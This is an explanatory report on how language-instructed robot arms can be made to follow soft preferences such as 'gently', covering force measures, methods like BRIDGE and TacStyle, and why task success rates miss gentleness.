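# Getting language-instructed robot arms to follow soft preferences such as gentleness

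## What a request for gentleness asks of a robot

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with picking up, moving and putting down objects. A manipulator is usually a jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper or a hand at its end. For decades, engineers had to program these arms for each job. Many research arms now try to follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "put the tomato in the bowl".

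People also say how they want things done. "Gently put the tomato in the bowl" asks the robot to move the tomato and to do so gently, and these two requests need different tests. A photograph of the finished scene can show whether the tomato is in the bowl, but usually not whether the arm put it there gently, because that depends on what happened on the way. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks, or what the robot should do, from styles, or how it should do it, and gives the example "pick the bottle gently".

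### One task, many motions

A robot arm can put a tomato in a bowl in many ways. It can approach the tomato from above or from the side, lift it just clear of the counter or swing it high over the table, and let go when the tomato rests on the bottom of the bowl or while it is still level with the rim. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, give similar examples, such as grasping a mug near its rim or near its base, and passing close to an obstacle or well clear of it. They call such choices execution preferences and point out that the right one depends on the user and the situation.

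In *LIBERO-PeRM*, a set of simulated test tasks for personalised manipulation, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat a preference as a way of selecting among the motions that complete a task, without changing the goal. They sort preferences by the part of the job each one constrains. Some concern the physical properties of the motion. Others concern how the robot performs a particular skill, such as placing a mug with its handle outward. A third group comes from a user's profile and affects which object or destination the robot chooses. "Gently" belongs mostly to the first group.

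A robot can reach the goal on every attempt and still choose a poor way of reaching it. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two simulated attempts at moving a black bowl onto a plate. In one, the arm drops the bowl partway and picks it up again. Both attempts count as successes because the bowl ends up on the plate. The drop doesn't damage the simulated bowl, but a similar drop might damage a tomato.

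### How a robot learns to follow an instruction

A robot arm's policy is the program that chooses its next movement, based on the instruction and what the robot senses. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are the dominant kind of policy in current research on language-instructed arms. Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on huge amounts of text and images, and training it further to produce robot actions.

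*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how this worked in RT-2, the 2023 Google model that gave the type its name. The model received a written prompt containing the instruction, and an image from the robot's camera. It returned a short string of numbers that specified the gripper's position, three rotation angles, and how far to open or close the fingers. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle began again. A simple job could take dozens of cycles. Later models often produce a batch of movements at a time (50 steps in the model that Hong and colleagues use), but the loop is much the same.

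RT-2's output can set how far the gripper's fingers close, but it includes no value for force. How hard the fingers press on a tomato therefore depends on the tomato's size and the underlying motor controller. A model with this kind of output cannot directly specify a light squeeze, however well it interprets the word "gently".

An ordinary VLA is a rule π(a | o, s, ℓ) that gives an action a based on the camera images o, the state s of the robot's joints and gripper, and the instruction ℓ. Hong and colleagues write the version that also responds to manner as π(a | o, s, ℓ, c), where c names the preference. In practice, c is more text at the end of the prompt. For example, they add "while grasping it low" to an instruction about moving a cup onto a plate. Any VLA will therefore accept the word "gently", but whether the word changes the movement depends on training.

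That training relies on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. Lee reports that for RT-2, Google bought 13 robots and had workers operate them for 17 months, through more than 130,000 tasks. In the standard format that *LA4VLA* (2026) describes, each recording holds the camera observations, the sequence of actions and a high-level instruction that states the goal. During training, the model predicts the action at some moment of a recording, and a program compares the prediction with what the operator did and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The basic method is imitation, so the model gets no separate signal for success or care beyond what the operators happened to show.

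Before using a trained model in a new kitchen, engineers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of demonstrations. Hong and colleagues, for instance, adapt a policy to each new simulated task with 100 demonstrations. Researchers then test the policy over many rollouts, which are complete attempts from the first movement to success or failure, because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time. The task success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the goal.

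### Why the training instructions leave out the manner

An instruction in a robot dataset is usually a label that someone attached to a recording, and it names the goal. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) audited the language in several of the most widely used datasets. The dataset behind RT-1, RT-2's predecessor, has more than 3.7 million instructions, but only 577 are distinct, and they use only 49 different words. Those words include "jalapeno" and "rxbar" but no word for manner, such as "gently", "slowly" or "carefully".

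Much of the repetition arises because people record the same job many times under one command. Suppose an operator puts a tomato in a bowl fifty times, sometimes carefully and sometimes hurriedly, and all fifty recordings are labeled with the same sentence. The data includes careful motions, but nothing in the labels distinguishes them from the hurried ones, so a policy that imitates the recordings would not learn from them to move carefully on request.

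The structure of the commands also has no slot for manner. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes robot-training language as mostly concise commands with a regular structure, and reduces it to an action, an object and a destination. In the running example, these are "put", "tomato" and "bowl", which leaves out "gently".

Some researchers have begun to write more detailed labels. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected 47,159 of the 972,247 recordings they had gathered from ten open datasets, and replaced instructions averaging 9.3 words with descriptions averaging 96.8. The new descriptions cover ten aspects of each motion, including which arm acts, where it touches the object and what path it takes. This is a large improvement for instructions such as "grasp it by the handle", but it may help less with "gently", since none of the ten headings mentions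 speed or force. The selection step also groups together near-duplicate recordings, which, according to the paper, often differ only in execution speed or small spatial offsets. That grouping suits most purposes, but for teaching gentleness it is worth keeping both slow and fast recordings of the same motion.

The recorded actions can lack detail, just as the instructions can. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tabero*, a benchmark and set of models for gentle manipulation, that most open datasets record gripper commands only as open or closed. Such recordings contain little variation in squeezing force for better labels to describe.

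### Soft preferences and hard constraints

A soft preference is a wish about how the robot does a task, which the robot can meet partly and trade off against other aims. A hard constraint is a limit the robot must never break, even if the task suffers. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) applies this distinction to drones. Keeping two metres from trees is a hard constraint, and a path that breaks it goes back to the planner for repair. Flying over grass rather than pavements is a soft preference, represented in the planner's map by a higher penalty for pavements than for grass.

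The same division applies to a robot arm working at a kitchen counter. "I'd like it slow and light" is a soft preference, and "never squeeze harder than 10 newtons" is a hard constraint. (A newton, N, is roughly the weight of a small apple.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm can choose between a quick motion that takes 4 seconds and squeezes with 12 N and a careful one that takes 8 seconds and squeezes with 5 N. Each motion's score is its time plus a weight times its force, and lower is better. With a weight of 0.2, the quick motion scores 6.4 and the careful one 9, so the arm chooses the quick motion. With a weight of 1, the quick motion scores 16 and the careful one 13, so it chooses the careful motion. The weight represents how much the user cares about gentleness relative to time. A hard limit of 10 N rules out the quick motion at any weight.

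"Gently" is usually a soft preference because the robot has to touch things to do its work, and it can touch them with more or less force. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot must at some moment go from applying no force to an object to applying some. Their method adds a penalty for harsh contact to the task reward, so a more valuable task justifies rougher handling. People also talk about force in degrees. Robledo and colleagues design for requests such as "apply a bit more pressure than before", which would make no sense if a motion were either gentle or not.

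But the person who says "gently" about a tomato generally also means "don't bruise it", and that requirement is not negotiable. It is also hard to enforce. *Evaluation of engineering properties for waste control of tomato* found a mean rupture force of about 51 N in compression tests, with individual fruits ranging from 34 to 75 N. A robot that used the mean as its force limit would burst some tomatoes. Damage also begins well before rupture. According to *Next-Generation Harvester Technologies*, a review of mechanised tomato harvesting, slow squeezing can break cells inside the fruit while the skin stays whole. The bruise shows only later, in storage or transport, so a tomato that looks fine to the user when it lands in the bowl may already be damaged.

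The other hidden limit is that "gently" should include not hurting someone who reaches for the bowl while the arm is moving. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, explains that the standard ISO 10218-2:2025 limits force and pressure when robots touch people, and that contact can either clamp a body part in place or push it aside. But this is an industrial standard, and ISO (2025) excludes from its scope places open to the public or to adults who are not at work, which would seem to rule out most kitchens.

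"Gently put the tomato in the bowl" is best read as a few upper limits that the robot must respect even if the tomato never reaches the bowl. Within those limits, the robot should prefer less force and smoother motion, to whatever degree the user cares about them. It may damage the tomato to save time if it treats gentleness only as a preference, or never pick the tomato up if it treats gentleness only as a constraint.

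### The quantities behind the word

Less of what, exactly? At least six physical quantities could be meant.

| Quantity | What it is | With the tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Grip force | How hard the fingers squeeze the object | The pinch that holds the fruit |
| Applied force | The net force the gripper passes to the object | Pressing the fruit onto the bottom of the bowl |
| Impact at first contact | A sudden rise in force when surfaces meet | Fingers snapping shut, or the fruit landing |
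| Speed | How fast the gripper travels | The trip from counter to bowl |
| Jerk | How abruptly the acceleration changes | A lurch at the start or the stop |
| Number of contacts | How often things touch, including by accident | A knock against the rim, a slip and a second grasp |

Grip force and applied force are the easiest to confuse. Take a tomato that weighs 1.2 N, hanging still between two fingers that each press inward with 3 N (again, invented numbers). Wu and colleagues define grip force from the readings at the two fingertips:

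F_grip = 2 · min(|F_left,z|, |F_right,z|)

Here z is the direction in which the fingers close, so the grip force is 6 N. The applied force is the sum of the two fingertip forces as vectors, with the sign reversed:

F_applied = −(F_left + F_right)

Reversing the tomato's push on the fingers gives the fingers' push on the tomato. The two inward pushes are equal and opposite, so they cancel, leaving the 1.2 N of upward friction that keeps the fruit from falling. If the arm then lowers the tomato to the bottom of the bowl and keeps going until it presses down with 4 N, the grip force is still 6 N, but the applied force now points downward and the bowl pushes back on the underside of the fruit. A robot can therefore hold a tomato lightly but push it hard into the bowl, or set it down gently after crushing it in its grip.

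The first formula uses the minimum because the two fingers may push with different forces. If the left finger pushes with 5 N and the right with 3 N, only 3 N on each side squeezes the object. The other 2 N pushes it sideways and counts as applied force. The factor of two is a convention that can cause confusion. If a machine compresses a tomato between two plates and reports 51 N, it is pressing with 51 N on each side, which is a grip force of 102 N by Wu and colleagues' definition.

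Grip force also has a lower limit. If friction between each rubber fingertip and the tomato's skin can support up to half the force pressing them together, each finger in the example must push with at least 1.2 N to hold its share of the weight, for a total grip force of 2.4 N. With any less, the tomato slips out and falls, which is rougher than a firmer grip.

A force sensor at the robot's wrist can miss a crushing grip because the gripper's inward pushes cancel out. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which an arm has to push its way through crowded objects. It defines gentleness by one limit on the net force and another on the largest force at any single point of contact, because a large force at one point is more likely to do damage and may not show up in the net force.

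Impact depends on how quickly force builds up. Huang and colleagues, who define gentleness as keeping impact small, compare two ways of pushing a heavy object with 20 N. Reaching that force in a fraction of a second is more likely to break something than building up to it over several seconds, although the final push is the same. In a gripper, the steady squeeze depends on how far past the tomato's surface the fingers are commanded to close, while the impact at first contact depends mainly on how fast they were closing.

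Many people would change speed first, and some systems treat it as the main control. *TempoVLA* (2026) has a language model choose among four speeds for the arm and reserves the slowest for "exceptionally delicate or fragile manipulation". But an arm can move slowly and still twitch. Higham and colleagues measure how smooth a motion is by its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *RoboEval* (2025), an evaluation suite for manipulation, assesses contact by counting collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the robot with itself, and slips of the object in the grasp.

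Improving one of these quantities can worsen another. Slower travel keeps the tomato in the fingers for longer. A lighter grip makes a slip more likely, and stopping a slip requires squeezing harder. It is also unclear from the word "gentle" which quantity to lower. The instructions for the language model in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) list "slower", "gentler" and "less force" together as requests to reduce something, with separate settings for velocity and force. "Slower" refers to velocity and "less force" to force, but "gentler" could refer to either or both.

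### From the word to the fingertips

To carry out the request, a person or a program first has to turn "gently" into specific settings, such as a grip force of about 5 N and a slow descent. Sensors and formal measures then have to show whether a given attempt kept to those settings. Those measurements, or people's judgements of which of two attempts was more careful, can be used to train the policy to move differently when an instruction includes that word. The policy's output still has to pass through a controller that regulates fingertip force many times a second, faster than a large model can usually respond. Because a trained policy can be wrong, a separate check can compare its planned movements with the hard limits before the arm carries them out.

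## How words such as "gently" are turned into settings

The right grip force for "gently" depends on the object. The simplest method, a lookup table that sets a 5 N grip and half speed whenever the word appears, can't account for this. The tomato in the running example weighs 1.2 N and needs a grip force of at least 2.4 N. A jar of sauce that weighs 6 N, with the same friction at the fingertips, needs at least 12 N (these numbers are also invented). That is more than the 10 N limit that protects the tomato, so no single grip force can hold the jar and also be safe for the tomato.

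The right value also depends on the action. *CLAW* (2026), a tool that generates whole-body robot motions with written descriptions, gives each kind of motion its own range of speeds. For running, the descriptions go from "at a jog" at 1.5 metres per second to "at full speed" at 3.0, and the tool assigns words to the speeds in between by linear interpolation. A phrase from the middle of the scale therefore means about 2.25 metres per second for running and a different speed for another kind of motion.

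Users also differ in how gentle they want a robot to be. Robledo and colleagues give the example of a robot that guides patients through physical rehabilitation, where some people may want a gentler touch that leaves them in control and others a firmer one that feels stable. To interpret some requests, the robot also needs a record of what it did last. "Gently" is an absolute request, which describes a manner outright, while "more gently than before" is a relative request, which the robot can only interpret as a change from an earlier attempt.

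Relying on a trained VLA to have learned what the word means, without explicit settings, is risky because small changes in wording can greatly affect its performance. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested how small edits to an instruction affect π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In simulation, π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another instruction lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points. These edits changed only nouns, and the score was task success, so they don't show directly what happens with adverbs. But they make it unsafe to assume that "gently", "softly" and "lightly" will produce the same motion. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on "gently" and "softly" gripped with 3.7 N on average for those words and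 14.5 N for "lightly", which was not in its training data.

Watts and Cui reduce the problem by having a language model rewrite each instruction into wording that the policy handles well, which raised success on unseen tasks by 16 to 27% relative to the unmodified instructions. A robot could similarly replace "lightly" with "gently" before acting. That would help with synonyms, but it would also erase the differences of degree that make up most of what people want to convey about force.

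### What people leave unsaid

People's instructions also leave out details a robot needs. Xu and Wu measured this by showing videos of a robot arm completing 15 simulated tasks to 50 college students with no robotics experience. For each video, the students wrote what they would naturally say to get another person to do the same task, producing 750 instructions in total. Xu and Wu had them address a person because people who believe they are talking to a robot may become unusually literal.

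The analysis breaks each task into events, such as placing one object in a bowl, and each event into an action, an object and a destination. Coverage is the share of these components that an instruction mentions at all. Groundedness is the share that it names outright, so the listener doesn't have to look around to know what the speaker means. Decomposition is the number of manipulations the instruction spells out, divided by the number the task requires. For a tomato, a pepper and an onion, the instruction "put the vegetables in the bowl" has a coverage of 1 because it mentions every component. Its groundedness is about 0.67 because the listener has to find the vegetables, and its decomposition is 0.33 because it spells out one manipulation of the three required.

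| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

As tasks grew, the students wrote somewhat longer instructions that left much more for the listener to fill in. Xu and Wu then used 120 simulated tasks to test how much each kind of omission lowered a robot's success rate. With everything spelled out, π0.5 completed 38.0% of attempts. The rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the instruction described an object or place that the robot had to find in the scene ("the yellow fruit" for a banana). It fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the object and destination, and by 15.2 when it gave only the purpose, as in "I want to clear the table".

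These numbers don't show how often people think "gently" but don't say it. The coding has no category for manner, and the students had to say what the user "wanted to accomplish", which encouraged them to name a goal. The study does show that people leave out information they expect a listener to supply, and a human helper would supply a good deal about tomatoes. Li and colleagues include prompts that convey a preference through context, but they leave out preferences that a robot would have to infer from earlier interactions.

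### Adverbs as adjustments

An early answer was to treat an adverb as a change to whatever the robot just did. Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, start from a motor skill, such as throwing a ball, that a few adjustable numbers control. The robot performs the skill with some setting τ, a person comments with an adverb phrase l, and the robot updates the setting:

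τ_new = τ + Λ(l, τ)

Λ is a learned function that takes a phrase such as "a little faster" and the current setting, and outputs an adjustment. The same phrase can therefore produce different adjustments for a slow throw and a fast throw.

Before Λ can use a phrase, a program has to turn it into numbers. The researchers gave each skill a set of axes, such as higher–lower and left–right, and treated words of degree as multipliers, with "a little" counting as 1 and "much" as 3. "A little higher and much more to the left" becomes [1, −3], which the program rescales to between −1 and 1. To get training data, they ran the skill with two settings and labelled the visible difference with an adverb phrase. They subtracted one setting from the other to get the adjustment that the phrase should produce.

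With only 30 examples, the ball-throwing program reached its target in 2.1 attempts on average, against 34.1 for a standard search method that received a numerical score after each throw. In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to slide a puck to a given spot. With 50 examples described by crowd workers, it took 3.6 attempts on average, against 16.3 for the standard method. Comments probably helped more than scores because an adverb indicates how to change the motion as well as how the attempt went.

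Spiegel and Konidaris give "crack the egg gently" as an example command, but neither of their experiments involved force. For each new skill, a person had to choose the axes and the robot had to relearn its adverbs. As with RT-2's output, an adverb can't lighten the grip if none of the settings affects force.

General-purpose language models have since removed much of this hand work. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a vision-language model sets the numbers that shape a motion and revises them after comments from the user. Without comments, the system completed 54% of attempts across 31 real tabletop tasks, compared with 35% for the best alternative. Up to three rounds of comments widened the gap in completion rate from 19 to 30 points. A preliminary experiment in *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026)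 comes closer to gentleness by mapping ambiguous instructions to a gripper opening and a grasping force. The paper gives "hold it tightly" as an example of the wording such a robot must interpret.

### Multiplying speed and force

A language model needs some information about the object, the gripper and the user to choose a force in newtons. It is easier for the model to choose a factor by which to multiply the planned force, because the planned motion already contains a reasonable value. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes BRIDGE, a system that uses such factors for robots that help people with tasks such as eating and washing.

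BRIDGE starts with a planned path made of waypoints, each with a time, position, speed and force. When the user speaks, the robot pauses and a language model (GPT-4.1) reads the transcribed words, a summary of the path and the most recent exchange. It returns multipliers for speed and force. A plain request to reduce one of these, such as "go slower", halves it, and a plain request to increase it doubles it. Words like "slightly" or "much" change the multiplier, which can range from about one third to about 3. The model can also set two flags. One stops the robot, and the model is instructed to use it only when the user explicitly says "stop". The other marks the request as unclear, and the robot then changes nothing and asks a question. On average, the motion changed 1.7 seconds after the user finished speaking.

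A request can cover the whole path, particular waypoints or the area around a part of the body. For "press harder near my elbow", with a factor k, a waypoint at distance r from the elbow has its force multiplied by

1 + (k − 1) · exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where σ is 7 cm. With k = 2, the force doubles at the elbow, rises by about 61% at 7 cm and by about 14% at 14 cm. A kitchen robot could use the same formula around the bowl, so that the arm slows for the last few centimetres and travels normally before that.

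The model uses the most recent exchange to interpret relative requests. After "go faster", the words "a little bit more" produce another, smaller increase in speed, and "undo that" applies the reciprocal of the last factor.

Multipliers don't account for the forces at which an object slips or bruises, so a system that uses them needs separate lower and upper limits. If the arm grips the tomato with 9 N and the user says "gentler" twice, halving the force each time leaves 2.25 N. This is below the 2.4 N needed to hold the tomato, so it falls. The cap of about 3 applies to each request, so two requests to press much harder could multiply the force by about nine.

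BRIDGE needs a planner that attaches a speed and a force to every waypoint, and a VLA does not normally provide these values. *TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies multipliers to π0.5 without retraining it. The VLA converts each word of an instruction into a long list of numbers before it produces any movement. The researchers put "quickly" in front of 30 instructions and averaged the numbers for that word, then did the same with "slowly". At run time, a program compares each word of a new instruction with the two averages. If a word is close enough to one of them, the program multiplies the gripper's commanded travel by 1.3 for "quickly" or 0.7 for "slowly". Otherwise it leaves the command unchanged.

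The main test measures only whether the arm moved faster when told "quickly" than when told "slowly", so guessing would score about 50%. Across 40 simulated tasks, the unmodified policy scored 52.6%, which suggests that the adverbs had almost no effect on it. With the multipliers, the score rose to 89.7%, and task success hardly changed (from 93.6% to 92.9%). The fast motions were typically 1.58 times as fast as the slow ones, while the commands differed by a factor of 1.86, so even a setting this direct did not carry over exactly into the movement.

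Lee and colleagues then tested the program on words they hadn't used to set it up. It classified "rapidly" and "swiftly" as fast 98.3% of the time and "at a slower pace" as slow 95.0% of the time, but it classified "carefully" as slow only 57.9% of the time. Someone can carry a tomato carefully at an ordinary speed by holding it well and keeping it clear of the rim, so the remaining classifications aren't necessarily errors, but a scheme whose only setting is speed can't represent this kind of care. "Gently" would probably be even harder to represent, because the multipliers don't change the gripper's commands.

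### A scale between two extremes

*TacStyle*, Robledo and colleagues' system, replaces the multiplier with a position on a scale that the robot learns from demonstrations. Suppose an operator records a robot putting a tomato in a bowl many times, with grips ranging from light to firm. Someone then labels only the gentlest and firmest recordings.

A network called the style encoder reads a whole recording ξ and outputs one number, z, called a latent value because nobody specifies in advance what it stands for. The policy is trained together with the encoder. It receives z along with the camera images, joint positions and touch readings, and learns to reproduce the operator's actions. When the fingers reach the tomato, all inputs except z may be identical in a gentle recording and a firm one, even though the operator's next action differs. The policy can predict both actions correctly only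 if z differs between the recordings, so training leads the encoder to store the style in z.

That alone does not produce a usable scale. The encoder might put the gentle recordings at 0, the firm ones at 1 and everything in between at 0.9, and then a request for something halfway would go wrong. *TacStyle* therefore adds a second term to the training objective, the proportionality loss:

L_prop = E[ (|z_i − z_j| − β · d(ξ_i, ξ_j))² ]

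E is the average over pairs of different recordings. The function d is the average distance between the robot's states at matching times in two recordings, and β is a learned constant that converts this distance into units of z. The loss is zero when gaps on the scale are exactly proportional to differences in behaviour.

Suppose there are three recordings, gentle, medium and firm, where the medium one differs from each of the others by 2 units and the extremes differ by 4. With β = 0.25, the gaps should be 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Placing the recordings at 0, 0.9 and 1 makes the first gap 0.4 too large and the second 0.4 too small, for an average loss of about 0.11. Placing them at 0, 0.5 and 1 reduces the loss to zero. The full objective is the imitation loss plus λ times L_prop, where λ sets how much an even scale matters relative to accurate imitation.

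When the robot is in use, a language model takes the encoder's place. It receives the two labelled ends of the scale, the current value of z and the user's request, and returns a new z. Its instructions state that style varies linearly along the scale. For "slightly more" or "slightly less", it should move z about 10 to 20% of the range towards the appropriate end, and for "much more" or "much less", about 30 to 40%.

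Suppose grip is set on a scale from 0 (gentlest) to 1 (firmest), and the last attempt used 0.6. "A bit more gently" then leads to a value between 0.4 and 0.5, and "much more gently" to one between 0.2 and 0.3. If force rises evenly from 3 N at 0 to 13 N at 1, the robot was gripping with 9 N, and "a bit more gently" lowers that to 7 or 8 N. Repeating the request with steps of 0.15 gives 7.5, 6, 4.5 and finally 3 N, where the scale ends. The operator held the tomato with that force in the gentlest recording, so in this example repeated requests cannot make the robot drop the fruit, whereas repeatedly halving the force could. However, the robot can never grip more gently than in the gentlest demonstration.

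### How well the scale worked

Robledo and colleagues ran two experiments. In simulation, an arm wiped a table with a cloth, and a lower path meant more pressure. The training set had 30 demonstrations at five heights. In the second experiment, a real arm and a person folded a T-shirt together, and the fold was looser or tighter depending on where the robot grasped the shirt. That training set had 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. The researchers then asked for seven wiping styles and five folding styles, some of them between the levels in the training data.

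*TacStyle* compares its method with policies that take the user's words directly as input, as a VLA does, and that were trained with labels for all or only some of the styles. Its method, with labels for just the two extremes, had the lowest average error in both tasks. The language-conditioned policies came close when they had labels for every style and did worst with labels for only the two extremes. The proportionality loss made a considerable difference in folding but little in wiping, where a few joints account for most of the variation.

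Words alone seem to be a poor guide, because a policy that learns from such phrases gets little help in telling neighbouring levels apart. The language model that wrote the labels described one wiping height as "firm pressure" and the next as "firm contact", and it used "softly" for the two lightest heights.

The methods differed more clearly on relative requests. Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers gave the robot the prompt "fold a bit more loosely than before" five times in a row, and *TacStyle* loosened the fold step by step. Starting from the loosest fold, it also tightened the fold step by step over three requests. The language-conditioned policy soon settled on one tightness, whichever direction the prompt asked for. A version that also received a description of the previous fold did no better. The numerical representations of "more tightly" and "more loosely" were close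 together, which fits this behaviour, as the phrases differ only in the word that gives the direction.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a tomato. The scale has one axis, so it cannot represent "firmly but slowly", an example the paper itself raises. If the operator's light grips also happened to be slow, the robot will slow down whenever someone asks for a lighter grip. A bigger problem is that the error measure is the distance between the gripper's intended and actual positions, with no measurement of force. In the wiping task, height is a fair stand-in for pressure because the table and cloth stay the same. But a finger position that barely holds a small tomato could crush a large one, so a robot could score well on position while squeezing much too hard.

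### When the request is unclear

A language model also wrote all of *TacStyle*'s test prompts, and each prompt referred to the one quality that the scale represents. Real users may say "this doesn't feel good", without naming a quantity or a direction. BRIDGE responds to such remarks with its clarification flag and a short, open question. To avoid steering the answer, the question mentions speed or force only if the user already has.

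The difficult part is recognising that a remark is a request. BRIDGE instructs its language model to ignore statements that contain no clear directive, such as "I'm happy today" and "I'm sore". But a human carer who heard "I'm sore" while washing someone's arm would probably take this as a request to be gentler.

A robot can treat vague words as weak evidence and combine them with something more concrete, instead of asking the user to clarify. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines them with physical corrections, such as a push on the arm. The robot represents the user's preferences as weights on features of the motion, for example speed or distance from an obstacle. A push shows that something should change but often alters several features at once. If someone lifts the arm away from the rim of the bowl and also slows it, the robot can't tell which change they wanted.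 If they also say "not so fast", the robot can tell that they wanted it to slow down.

For each remark, language models estimate which features it concerns and how far each weight should shift, and assign the estimate a confidence m from 0 to 1. The method treats the estimated shift as a noisy measurement of what the user wants, and one suggested formula for the spread of the noise is k(1 − m)/(ε + m). With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, a confidence of 0.9 gives a spread of 0.1, and a confidence of 0.2 gives about 2.7. A clear instruction therefore has a strong effect on the weights, while after a vague one they depend mostly on the push. In simulated driving and manipulation, Abi Nader and colleagues report that the method cut the error in the learned preferences by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining pushes and remarks in simpler ways.

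Eighteen potential users aged 74 to 90 tested BRIDGE on three tasks, in which a robot scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry washcloth. Each person did every task three times, once with the full system, once with a version that obeyed but never spoke, and once with a robot that paused to listen and then carried on unchanged. The full system asked a clarifying question after 17% of utterances, and participants welcomed the questions. All of them preferred the version that spoke. In the feeding task, where the robot was set to start slowly, people raised its speed to three or four times the original.

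The washcloth task tested changes in force. Participants gave high ratings for success even to a robot that did not act on their instructions, and those ratings did not differ significantly from the ratings for the full system. Some said they had felt the force change when it hadn't. In the scratching task, where a sticker marked the target, they noticed the failure at once. If a user asks for a gentler touch and then seems satisfied, that is therefore weak evidence that the robot pressed more lightly.

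## How gentleness is measured and checked

Completing a task is also weak evidence that the robot was gentle, because simulated benchmarks usually measure success by comparing the positions of objects with a goal.

### What success rates leave out

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), two engineers watched videos of 908 successful attempts by three VLAs and rated the quality of each as high, medium or low. The four simulated tasks were picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it in another. The benchmark counts a pick-up as successful once the robot has lifted the right object by 2 cm for five consecutive frames. For a high rating, the robot also had to go straight to the object and lift it without hesitating or dropping it. Repeated drops earned a low rating. The engineers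 agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third person settled their disagreements.

Of the 908 successes, 404 received a high rating and 307 a low one. Two of the models, SpatialVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), had almost the same number of successes, 406 and 386, but 241 of SpatialVLA's were rated high, compared with 131 of π0's. The gap was widest in picking up objects, where 132 of SpatialVLA's 191 successes were rated high, compared with 51 of π0's 161. In putting one object in another, π0 had many more successes (72 against 42) but only one more high rating (25 against 24).

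None of these models succeeded on more than 38.2% of its attempts at any task, so one might expect the gap to close as policies improve. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, tested seven policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, and six of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Among these, π0.5 reached 96.6% and another VLA, X-VLA, reached 95.8%, which most people would call a tie. The researchers then measured how abruptly each policy changed its commands, by comparing every command a_t with the two before it:

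a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}

One measure of jerkiness is how much the step between consecutive commands changes. Commands of 1, 2 and 3 give 0 because both steps are +1, while 1, 3 and 1 give −4 because the step goes from +2 to −2. The average size of this change was 0.124 for π0.5 and 0.245 for X-VLA, so X-VLA's commands were about twice as jerky at the same level of success.

The policies also differed in how much they disturbed the rest of the scene. VLA-JEPA, a policy trained partly by predicting what would happen next, succeeded 97.1% of the time, half a percentage point more than π0.5. But π0.5 moved the objects it should have left alone about 19 times as far as VLA-JEPA did.

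Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of safety in robotic manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, since unsafe behaviour can persist in successful attempts. The two comparisons above support that warning for clumsy motion, but they don't show whether the robots were gentle, because neither measured force. Drops and collisions are visible on video, but a tomato held with 4 N looks much like one held with 8 N.

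### Four measures of force

The Tabero benchmark, by Wu and colleagues, records the forces at both fingertips 20 times a second and reduces each attempt to four numbers, two for grip force and two for applied force.

| Measure | Definition | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grip force | Mean grip force during contact | A squeeze that is too firm throughout | A short, hard pinch |
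| Peak grip force | Mean of the top 5% of grip-force readings in the attempt | Fingers snapping shut, or a sudden squeeze after a slip | A pinch that fills much less than 5% of the readings |
| Average applied force | Mean size of the net force during contact | Steady pushing or dragging | A crushing grip, since the two sides cancel |
| Peak applied force | Mean of the top 5% of net-force readings in the attempt | A knock against the rim, or a hard press into the bowl | A crushing grip, or a very brief knock |

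Suppose the robot holds the tomato for 100 readings, or five seconds. For 95 of them the grip force is 4 N, and for the other 5, a quarter of a second in all, it is 20 N. (The numbers are illustrative.) The average grip force is

(95 × 4 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 4.8 N

The top 5% of the readings are the five at 20 N, so the peak grip force is 20 N. If the user wants the grip to stay below 8 N, the average is within that limit but the peak far exceeds it, so reporting only the average would make the grasp look gentle.

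The peak measure is also an average, so it can miss a brief spike in force. If one reading is 20 N and the other 99 are 4 N, the top five average 7.2 N, which passes. The peak also depends on the length of the attempt, because Wu and colleagues take the top 5% of readings over all of it. If the arm spends another five seconds approaching the tomato with empty fingers, the original trace has 200 readings. The top ten are then five 20s and five 4s, and the peak falls to 12 N although the robot squeezed exactly as hard.

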